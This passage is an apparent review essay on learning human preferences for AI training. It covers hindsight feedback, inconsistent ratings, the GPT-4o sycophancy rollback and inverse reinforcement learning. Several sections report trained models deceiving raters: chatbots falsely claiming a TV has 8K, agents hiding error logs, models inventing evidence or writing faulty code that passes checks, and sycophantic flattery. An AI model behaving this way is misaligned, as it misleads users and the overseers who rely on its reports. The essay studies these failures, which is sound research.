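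People answer inconsistently when they judge AI systems. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four language models side by side, then rated each conversation from 0 to 100 and ranked the models. The model a person rated highest was also the one they ranked first only 68.8% of the time, although they were judging the same conversations in the same sitting. Their behaviour matched their stated preferences even less often. The model they spoke to first, or wrote the most to, was their stated favourite in only 30–39% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. Unlike the reversals with bets, these mismatches have no known direction, so some may be ordinary noise.

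This inconsistency limits how well any model can predict people's judgements. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and had it rank the same conversations for them. It picked the person's favourite 40.1% of the time, so developers who replace human labellers with simulated ones add another gap between the labels and what users prefer.

### When the answer costs nothing

People also tend to say they would pay more for something than they do pay when the money is real, which economists call hypothetical bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) pooled 28 studies that measured both amounts in the same way. The median ratio of stated to actual value was 1.35, and a few studies found much larger ratios.

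If people overstated the value of every option by the same amount, it would do little harm to a reward model, because the ranking would stay the same. The ranking changes only if they overstate some options more than others. For example, a labeller may sincerely prefer a thorough 600-word summary because they don't have to read forty of them in a morning. An official who does might prefer 100 words.

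Kirk and colleagues asked participants how much they would pay each week for each of the four models. On average, people said they would pay 43 cents more for a model trained on their own past ratings than for a generic one. Nobody had to pay, and the researchers recommend that future studies use real stakes. The stated prices still support the ranking, since they put the four models in the same order as the ratings did, but they are weak evidence of whether anyone would buy a subscription.

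### What people ask of an AI and what they reward

Developers could also skip the comparisons and ask people directly what they want. The PRISM dataset, which a team led by Kirk collected in 2023, lets researchers check such statements against behaviour. People from 75 countries first said how important various qualities, such as factuality, safety and creativity, were to them in an AI. They then had conversations with models from a pool of 21 and rated up to four answers to the same prompt.

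*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 of these ratings from 1,396 people. Length, which the survey never mentioned, had the strongest link with the ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than the alternatives scored 5.6 points higher out of 100, with the other measured features held equal. Relevance to the prompt was linked to an increase of 3.7 points, and lists and headings to an increase of 1.9. Refusals and disclaimers were linked to a decrease of 2.1 points. Cautious wording made no difference, although people had rated the importance of safety at 80.5 out of 100 on average.

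Chen and colleagues chose a textual feature to stand for each of seven qualities, such as the density of numbers and names for factuality. On average, people who rated a quality as more important gave no more weight to its feature, but they gave relatively higher ratings to models that other participants had found strong on that quality. The apparent gap between stated and actual preferences therefore doesn't mean that people misreported their priorities. It depends partly on how researchers measure the quality, since someone can care about factual answers without caring how many numbers they contain.

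Requests about a specific feature were more informative about how much that feature mattered to people. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, but their relative priorities among the seven qualities didn't predict how much length mattered to them. To find out how long summaries should be, a developer should therefore ask about length.

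Chen and colleagues then tried to predict which of two answers a person would rate higher. A simple model trained on other people's ratings was right 65.8% of the time. Adding the most useful information about the individual raised accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points, while using a better model without any personal information raised it by 1.11 points.

People do differ in stable ways in the same data, especially over length. If the estimated variation follows a normal distribution, about one person in eleven prefers shorter answers, other things being equal. But the typical participant had only six conversations, which is too few to tell who those people are. When Chen and colleagues estimated people's tastes separately from two halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of only about 0.02. Simulated people with stable tastes of the estimated size produced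 similarly low correlations. The 0.13-point gain therefore reflects how little the researchers knew about each person as well as how similar people are.

*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) asked 60 readers to complete a survey about their reading habits and tastes, then choose the one they preferred from each of 100 pairs of short literary passages. Readers agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted that reader's other choices with about 76% accuracy. The best model that used survey answers, after training on other readers' choices, reached about 62%. Chung and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the lower accuracy: the survey may have missed what mattered, 60 readers may be too few, or what people say about their taste may conflict with what they choose.

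The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Chung and colleagues trained each personal model for ten rounds and reported the round that scored best on the test pairs. With only ten test pairs at a time, picking the best round can raise the score considerably by luck. A simpler method without this selection scored only about 62% using a reader's own choices. Watching people choose may well reveal more than asking about their tastes, but *LiteraryTaste* doesn't establish how much more.

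*PRISM-X* tests whether preferences last, using 530 people who had contributed to the original dataset two years earlier. When they were shown what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% said it still reflected their preferences. This is weak evidence of stability, since people readily agree with their own words, especially general ones.

The models provide better evidence. Kirk and colleagues trained one model on everyone's 2023 ratings and another that also adapted to each individual. When people compared first answers without knowing which model had written them, they chose the individual model's 31.8% of the time, the pooled model's 28.5% and the generic model's 22.0%. They chose answers from a fourth model, which received a written description of the user, 17.7% of the time. Its answers were also the shortest and came from fairly small models, so this result doesn't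 show that written descriptions work badly in general. The trained models kept their advantage in conversations about emotional wellbeing, a topic that the original dataset didn't cover.

Preferences from 2023 thus carried over to new conversations and a new topic, but much of what carried over was a taste for longer answers. In both years people judged answers on a screen, and those judgments don't show whether the answers served them well afterwards.

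### Is there a stable preference to carry over?

These findings bear on an old dispute between psychologists and economists. Slovic and others hold that people often have no existing preference and construct one when asked, using whatever the question brings to mind. Students think of the prize when they price a bet and of the odds when they choose between bets, and neither answer is a distorted report of a truer value. If so, a proxy task may create the preference it appears to measure, and there may be no stable preference to transfer.

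Plott, who had failed to explain the reversals away, defended the opposite view in *Rational Individual Behaviour in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). According to his discovered preference hypothesis, people have consistent preferences but need practice and incentives to discover them. He argued that people's first answers in an unfamiliar task are impulsive, but that their choices come to reflect what they want after repeated decisions with real consequences.

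Some of the best evidence for Plott's side comes from List's *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003). List gave people at a sports-card show one of two collectibles at random and offered to swap it for the other. If people's preferences didn't depend on which item they received, about half of them should have swapped. Experienced traders came close to that, while novices usually kept what they had. List also tested why the groups differed and found that experience itself played a significant part, so it wasn't just that people who hate parting with things never become traders.

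Incentives alone don't seem to be enough. In their 1971 paper, Lichtenstein and Slovic also had 14 students play the bets for real money, after seeing each pair three times and being reminded of their earlier answers. In 56% of the cases where these students chose the safe bet, they still put a higher price on the long shot. List's traders also had long experience of a market where bad trades lose money. Labellers rarely get comparable experience, because they seldom learn what happened to the person who relied on an answer. Even the official may never find out that a summary left out a corroded bearing.

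If people construct their preferences, the proxy task has to bring to mind the same considerations as the real one. For instance, labellers could decide whether to close the bridge before they say which summary they prefer. If people instead discover their preferences, labellers need practice and feedback.

People plausibly have fairly stable concerns, such as accuracy, brevity and effort, but give them different weight depending on the task. Their differences over length are stable across separate conversations, which would not happen if they constructed every answer from scratch. But they also disagree with themselves about their favourite model in nearly a third of cases, so they don't seem to have one settled ranking either. A change in weights could flip the preference for photographs over ingredient lists even if people's concerns stayed the same.

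### Are preferences the right target?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) accept that people construct their preferences, but they conclude that developers should usually aim at something other than preferences. A preference only ranks two options and leaves out the reason for the ranking. One labeller may choose a summary because it is short and another because it is accurate. Their labels are identical, but they will disagree about a summary that is short and wrong. Predicting what people would endorse in a new case therefore requires information about the values that produced their choices.

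Tan and colleagues also doubt that people can always weigh their values against each other. They give the example of choosing between life in a democracy with a risk of severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. A person may think neither option is better without thinking they are equal, since a small improvement to one wouldn't make it the better one. If a labelling task requires the person to choose between such options, it will still record a preference.

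Tan and colleagues propose that an AI system should meet standards appropriate to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. For the bridge summaries, a standard might require mentioning every defect that affects the decision to close the bridge. The smooth summary that omits the bearing defect would then fail, however many labellers like it. They would keep learned rewards for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade one value against another.

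Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, reach a similar position by studying social norms. The same person may welcome material from a comedy-writing assistant that they would object to from a teaching assistant. The two settings have different standards, so a preference learned in one can fail in the other without the person being inconsistent. A reward model that ignores the setting will mix up the two standards.

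Even with a standard, someone still has to judge whether a summary meets it, and developers may well collect those judgements with the same hurried clicks. But the question becomes narrower. "Does this summary mention the bearing?" has a correct answer that a labeller can look up in the report, and the answer is the same for someone deciding whether to close a bridge. Fiction offers few questions of that kind. The readers in *LiteraryTaste* had no agreed standard to apply, and how well a system writes stories for them depends in large part on their preferences.

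## What happens when people rate an answer before they see its consequences?

People who rate advice as soon as they receive it have to predict how it will turn out, whereas readers who have just finished a story already know whether they enjoyed it. If the adviser can influence that prediction, it can get a high rating by making its advice sound promising.

### A rating that contains a forecast

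Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, distinguish two values that a rating could measure. Foresight value is the utility a person expects from an interaction, given their beliefs when it ends. Hindsight value is the utility that a model of the world predicts from what the person goes on to do. Both average utility over possible outcomes, but foresight value weights the outcomes by the person's beliefs, which the conversation has just shaped, while hindsight value uses a model that developers can keep separate from the conversation.

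Suppose a shopper needs a TV with 8K resolution and none of the three TVs in a shop has it. A purchase that meets the need is worth 1, one that doesn't is worth −1, and no purchase is worth 0. An honest chatbot says that no TV qualifies, and the shopper leaves with 0. A dishonest one says that the cheapest TV has 8K. If the shopper is 95% convinced, the expected value of buying it is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9, but the hindsight value is −1. Training on ratings given at the end of the conversation therefore rewards the false claim, whether or not the chatbot intends to deceive.

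Labellers also have to forecast how the AI will behave. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a labeller who compares two paths for an agent, one of which is quicker but takes more skill to follow safely. If the labeller wrongly expects the trained agent to act perfectly, they will prefer the quicker path, and an agent trained on that preference may fail catastrophically.

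### Satisfied customers with the wrong TV

Liang and colleagues trained two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to advise customers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. The chatbot could see a table of three options, with the price and eight features of each, though some features were unspecified. Customers couldn't see the features and had to ask about them.

True utility depended on what the customer ended up with. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an option that didn't meet the customer's requirement scored −1. Buying one that did scored the lowest qualifying price divided by the price paid. For example, a customer who needs an 8K TV and pays $1,860 when the cheapest costs $1,438 scores 0.77.

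When the chatbots were trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while true utility fell. In the shopping task, Llama-2-7B trained with reinforcement learning reached a satisfaction score of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. Only a failed purchase scores below zero, so at least 71% of customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement. On average, customers would have done better to buy nothing. Satisfaction and utility also diverged in the restaurant and course tasks.

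Liang and colleagues then delayed the feedback. Customers chose an option, learned whether it met their requirement, and only then said which chatbot they preferred. The same model trained on this feedback reached a true utility of 0.18, with a lower satisfaction score of 0.41. A method that trains directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, reached a true utility of −0.51 with immediate feedback and 0.18 with hindsight feedback, so a badly trained reward model can't be the whole explanation.

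A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers in these experiments and supplied all the training feedback, about 11,000 comparisons per task. To check its preferences, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the model in all ten. This is encouraging but thin evidence, since ten matches out of ten would still happen about 5% of the time if the true rate of agreement were only 74%.

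A separate study tested the trained chatbots with 200 people, who each had one shopping conversation. They rated the chatbot, learned whether anything they had bought met the requirement, and then rated the chatbot again. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the item, and the regret rate was based on these choices.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
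|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost the same rating before people saw the outcome, so a developer using those ratings would have had no reason to choose the better one. However, the purchases were imaginary, and the researchers assigned each requirement. They also designed the tasks so that the chatbot knew facts the customer needed but couldn't check, a situation in which a misleading forecast can do the most damage.

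### Simulating the consequences

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people suffer bad ones to collect training data would be unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore propose hindsight simulation, in which a model generates a plausible outcome and the rater sees it before giving feedback. The simulated outcomes don't have to be accurate, because their errors don't depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can't raise its score by making them look better. When Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself instead of relying on the much larger model, true utility was still positive, at 0.12.

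A simulation has to stop somewhere, and later consequences can still change which answer was better. If the simulation runs for N steps, Liang and colleagues show that the omitted consequences can shift the comparison between two options by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is a discount factor, the weight of each step's reward relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 when the rater sees no later steps, 3.1 after ten and 0.05 after fifty. The limit shrinks only because distant consequences count for little. With that discount, a bridge that fails after a thousand steps hardly affects the total, however many people are on it.

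Raters also need to see consequences that reveal an answer's errors. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but a chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 one did. The customer bought that one and found that it had adjustable racks. This outcome would not have revealed the cheaper option, so training on it would not have discouraged the error. Showing raters the facts about every option would have exposed it.

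For the bridge summaries, a labeller could choose a summary, decide whether to close the bridge and then read about the corroded bearing. This kind of hindsight is easy to provide because the inspection report already contains the answer. Simulating what would happen to the bridge is much harder, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

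### Raters who see only part of the work

Raters may also miss things that have already happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that can skip a software installation, attempt it normally, or attempt it with error messages switched off. The rater sees only a log. A successful installation leaves a message in the log whether or not error messages are on, so an empty log means the agent either skipped the installation or failed and hid the error.

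Suppose skipping is worth 0, a visible failure −5, and a hidden failure −6 because the user will waste time tracking it down. A rater who thinks an empty log hides a failure with probability p values it at −6p, which is higher than −5 whenever p is below 5/6. Training therefore teaches the agent to hide its errors unless the rater is more than 83% sure that an empty log means a hidden failure.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning the agent scores higher while raters overestimate it more. Suspicious raters can cause the opposite problem, overjustification, where the agent sacrifices real value to stop raters underestimating it. Suppose successful installations normally print no message, and the rater assumes that silence means the agent skipped the step. The agent then learns to print long logs that the user doesn't want.

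They prove that at least one of these problems occurs when training on a partial view leads to the wrong policy, provided that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. The proof compares the policy that looks best with the one that is best. The policy that looks best has a higher apparent score and a lower true score, so its apparent score minus its true score is larger. This difference equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so raters must either overestimate this policy more than the best one or underestimate it less.

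Developers could try to correct for what raters believe. Lang and colleagues did this with simulated raters in four cases where the standard method had chosen a bad policy, and found the best policy in three, one of them by luck. The correction can fail even when developers know the rater's beliefs perfectly. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so developers can't learn how much the user minds the difference from any number of comparisons. Rating in hindsight can also help with hidden work, since the user eventually finds out if the program won't run.

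### Raters who run out of time

People who have all the information they need to check an answer may still lack the time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 people three minutes each to judge answers about long passages, and ten students ten minutes to judge computer programs. RLHF raised the share of the models' answers that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but barely raised the share that were correct. The share of wrong reading answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the few simple tests people tried.

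Later work casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model never saw the passages. The language model could therefore learn to be convincing but had little chance to learn to answer correctly. Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as part of a realistic evaluation, but they hadn't mentioned it in their paper.

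When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human ratings. The original experiment is still evidence that hurried raters accept more wrong answers when training rewards persuasiveness and can't reward correctness. It is weak evidence of how often this happens when the reward model can check the facts. Chandna and colleagues still consider the risk real, noting that companies' systems have learned to mislead people when the feedback came from users rather than paid annotators.

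### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that its answers were too focused on pleasing users. Besides flattering them, the answers validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

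The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, the model did well in offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions, and in A/B tests, in which a small group of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update because users had liked it. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

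The A/B tests offered little protection because they measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which mostly show whether people like an answer at the time. A model that learns to please people in the moment will do better on those measures.

The case doesn't show that thumbs ratings alone made the model sycophantic. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Neither account compares versions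 with and without the thumbs signal, or measures what happened to people who followed the model's advice.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) partly fills a gap in the theory by giving conditions under which a bias in preference data skews the reward and then changes the trained model's behaviour.

### When the regret comes before the rating

Some users have already seen the consequences by the time they rate a conversation. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated. They looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or in which people handed the AI decisions that depended on their own values. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

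The ratings fell well below average when there were signs that the AI had already distorted a person's value judgements or actions. Some users, for example, sent messages the AI had drafted, then said the words weren't really theirs. But conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs still got above-average ratings, presumably because the users didn't know the beliefs were false.

The forecast account predicts this pattern, but part of it comes from how Sharma and colleagues identified the cases, because they often counted expressions of regret among the signs. Severe cases were also rare, and even the most common type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations.

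Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They ran best-of-n with up to 32 answers on 360 prompts designed to provoke problematic answers. The rate of such answers didn't change much as n increased. The reward model didn't favour them, as users apparently did, but it didn't select against them either.

### Choosing the assistant that agrees

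In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people each to describe a personal situation and discuss it briefly with three unlabelled assistants, a sycophantic one that affirmed their views, a neutral one and one that challenged them. When asked which assistant they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than others to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

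In a separate experiment, 1,364 people were assigned to one of the three assistants or to no AI. Those with an assistant had twelve conversations with it over three weeks about personal dilemmas, many of which involved a questionable decision. Users of the sycophantic assistant found it more helpful than users of the neutral one did and felt better after each conversation. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They also became nearly as inclined to seek advice from the assistant as from friends and family.

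The harm was modest. The sycophantic assistant didn't reduce the time people spent with others, and it affected their emotional well-being no differently from the other assistants. One group of people chose an assistant and a different group used one for three weeks, so the experiments can't show that anyone came to regret their choice. They do show that a developer who asked people which assistant they preferred would have missed a harm that appeared within three weeks. Users might miss it too, because someone who enjoys time with friends a little less has no obvious reason to blame a chatbot.

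### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies often rank posts by predicted engagement, such as whether a user will reply or linger, instead of asking for ratings. They treat engagement as a sign that people want to see the post. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this assumption on Twitter. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that the platform's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

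Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the chronological feed, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so engagement was a poor guide to which political tweets people said they wanted.

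Milli and colleagues then reranked each user's tweets by those answers. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. It was about as hostile towards those opponents as the algorithm's feed. Ranking by what people said they wanted removed some of what they disliked, but could also have reinforced their existing views. The reranking used only about twenty tweets per user, so a larger pool might have included civil tweets from the other side.

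Even when people think carefully about a tweet before rating it, they rate it before they experience its effects. Their answer shows that they would rather not see more angry posts, but it doesn't show how reading such posts for a year would affect them.

### When is an immediate rating good enough?

Immediate ratings are often right. OpenAI still describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Raters can also see many consequences right away, such as whether a translation reads well or a program runs.

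In Liang and colleagues' human study, people's immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the hindsight-trained chatbot, but not significantly for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback. People did the same task in both cases, so the usefulness of their ratings seems to have depended on whether the chatbot had learned to influence them, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

Long-run outcomes are also hard to measure. Ibrahim and colleagues found that social satisfaction fell by about 0.2 standard deviations. To have the customary 80% chance of detecting a difference that small between two versions of a model, developers would need about 390 people per version, each using it for three weeks, whereas a labeller can compare two answers in minutes. In the study, about 16% of those assigned an assistant didn't complete every session.

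Outcomes also depend on luck, so a rater who sees only one bad result may mark down good advice. Averaging over many cases reduces this noise but takes more data. Milli and colleagues point to experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, that found ranking algorithms had no significant effect on political hostility. That could mean the effects fade, take longer to develop, or work through what other people post.

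*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) proposes a middle course, in which developers ask users to judge an answer again after they have had time to act on it. This suits tasks where the outcome arrives within days and the user can recognise it. A shopper, for example, knows within a week whether the TV they bought has 8K. An official could rate the summary of a bridge inspection again after reading the full report, but if they close the bridge, nobody will find out whether it would have held.

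## What must be assumed about people to infer preferences from their choices?

A developer can record which of two summaries a labeller chose, but not why. The labeller may have preferred summary A, wrongly believed that it covered every defect, skipped the second half of summary B, or hit the wrong button. The label is the same in every case. Inferring preferences from it therefore requires assumptions about how the labeller's beliefs, effort and mistakes affect the choice, as well as their preferences.

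*Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) gives the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes people know the opening hours will conclude that this person wanted a walk. The essay is about inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from people's actions, but the same problem arises when the action is a click on a summary.

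### Opposite preferences, identical behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked how much people's behaviour can show about their preferences without assumptions about how they choose. They describe a person as a reward function, which specifies how much the person values each option, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A learner has to infer both parts from behaviour alone.

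Suppose a labeller always picks A over B. They might value A at 1 and B at 0 and pick whatever they value most, or value A at −1 and B at 0 and pick whatever they value least. In general, a perfect maximiser of a reward R and a perfect minimiser of −R behave identically on every task, so observing more choices can't distinguish them.

Armstrong and Mindermann also show that any reward function fits any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner, such as one that produces the same actions whatever the person wants. Therefore, if an AI serves someone without assuming anything about their planner, then whatever it does, some reward function that fits all the evidence makes its loss at least half of the worst possible.

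When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually favour the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. A simplicity prior gives simpler explanations a higher starting probability, but it hardly distinguishes a planner that maximises a reward R from one that minimises −R, because turning one into the other takes little more than two minus signs.

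A simplicity prior may even favour absurd explanations. One is that people want to do exactly what they do, so every action they take has a reward of 1 and every alternative has a reward of 0. A program that encodes this explanation needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic explanation also has to specify people's biases, such as how much an irrelevant number changes the price they will pay for chocolate, and why it changes the price of wine less. This part of the argument is less secure, because program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that realistic explanations are long.

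However, they see "no reason for despair". People often agree about one another's motives, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Even the modest assumption that people choose what they prefer more often than not rules out the worst case, in which they are minimisers. The Bradley–Terry formula already contains this assumption, since it gives the option with the higher score a better than even chance of being chosen. So the theorem gives no reason to expect that, in general, RLHF will learn the reverse of what people want. But the assumption is false wherever people are systematically wrong, as when most customers believe a chatbot's false claim about a TV, and their choices alone won't reveal the mistake.

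### A wrong model that predicts well

Steinhardt and Evans explain why such an error can go unnoticed. In their example, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. But if a shortcut to the goal appears, the model wrongly predicts that the person will carry on with the boring task.

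A model that included the goal could be right on all 100 days. But if small errors elsewhere made it wrong on two of those days, it would score 98%, less than the wrong model. Developers who pick the model that best predicts the labels can therefore pick one that is further from the truth and transfers worse.

In a simulation by Steinhardt and Evans, Alice had nine days to write a paper and put it off until the last day. They first applied a learner that assumed she chose optimally apart from random noise. After six days it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper, since an optimal agent who cared would have written it on day one. When she finally wrote it, that probability only returned to roughly its starting value, because the learner now treated all her behaviour as noise. A second learner, which allowed for the possibility that Alice gave too much weight to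 the immediate effort of writing, never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

Labelling tasks provide little evidence about goals like Alice's, because a comparison takes minutes and usually comes from someone the learner can't follow over time. Steinhardt and Evans warn that brief observations of many different people are a poor substitute for a long record of one person.

Even perfect prediction of people's choices may not be enough to infer their preferences. The last example is Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour accurately in a wide range of circumstances, but an assistant that kept offering him cigarettes wouldn't be helping him. People who reject the theory rely on what they know about addiction, while a learner that only predicts choices has no basis for rejecting it.

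### Options that the person never considered

With more than two options, learners often use a generalisation of the Bradley–Terry formula, the Boltzmann model:

P(choosing c) = exp(β × r_c) / sum of exp(β × r) over all the options

Here β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The sum covers every option the person could have chosen, so the learner has to assume what those options were.

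*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

Freedman and colleagues tested what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person had, using simulated grids with patches of lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route from one set of options, while the robot assumed a different set. The researchers sorted the errors into five classes and ran 24 cases of each. The median loss was 0 in every class, so the error often did not affect how well the robot then performed.

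In one class, however, the mean loss was 2.06, compared with 0.23 or less in the others, and the worst single case lost 24.7. In this class, the person's and the robot's sets of routes only partly overlapped, and the best route was in the robot's set but not the person's. The person's choice could then be the worst route in the robot's set. In one such case, the person reluctantly took a long route through lava, and the robot inferred that they liked long routes and lava.

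Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, which makes that kind of error less likely. But the robot in the peanut example assumed too many and still got the shopper's tastes backwards. The same happened when they gave the simulated person a more realistic bias, so that the person considered only routes that end at the goal. The robot assumed a wider set and lost 0.67. Most of their option sets were random, so the averages don't show how often real oversights cause harm.

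This problem can also affect comparison labels, even though both options are on the screen. A labeller who reads only the first lines is choosing between two openings, so a learner that assumes they read everything will draw unfounded conclusions about the rest of the text.

### Which errors does inference tolerate?

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exactly how far people can depart from a model of their behavior before a learner with unlimited data gets their reward wrong. That limit depends on what the learner needs to get right.

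A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model can still identify the best policies when people's choice probabilities are quite different from the formula, as long as people take the best action more often than any worse one and take every action at least occasionally. If the learner has to rank all policies correctly, the model can be wrong only in its value of β. A learner that assumes people always choose optimally needs that assumption to be exactly right.

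The first result supports the view that modest assumptions about people may be enough. But developers usually stop short of the optimal policy, so they also depend on how the reward model ranks imperfect policies, where much less error is tolerable.

None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of the effects of people's actions. Skalse and Abate required the learned reward to have exactly the same best policies as the true reward, and supposed that a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly correct results. But in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they found that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

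Even with a correct model of how a person chooses, the preferences inferred from their choices may not carry over to a new environment. Suppose a commuter takes a bus that reaches the office 90% of the time and a park the other 10%. The ride is worth 9 on average if the commuter values the office at 10 and the park at 0, but also if they value the office at 0 and the park at 90. Both valuations explain the commuter's behaviour equally well, but if the bus stops going to the park, only the first still gives a reason to take it. The 2022 paper proves that none of the standard models of the chooser can guarantee the right policy when the consequences of actions change. This matters for proxy tasks because clicking on a summary has very different consequences from making a decision about a bridge.

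### Do people judge clips by rewards or by decisions?

When people compare video clips of an agent, the learner also needs to assume what they are comparing. The usual assumption is that they prefer the clip in which the agent collects more reward, known as the partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far the agent fell short of the best it could have done, which is its regret. In a task without chance events,

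regret = V(start) − (reward collected + V(end))

where V is the most reward an agent could still earn from that position.

Suppose an agent starts five steps from its goal and receives a reward of -1 for each step it takes. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away.

| Clip | Reward collected | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −2 | −3 | 0 |
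| Away from the goal | −2 | −7 | 4 |

A learner that uses partial return in the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will split evenly between these clips, while one that uses regret predicts that 98% will prefer the first.

Knox and colleagues tested the two models with a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. The reward was 50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, and each move carried a small penalty that depended on the road surface, coins and roadblocks. They recruited people online, explained the rewards to them as dollar amounts, and let them drive the van. Each person then compared 40–50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

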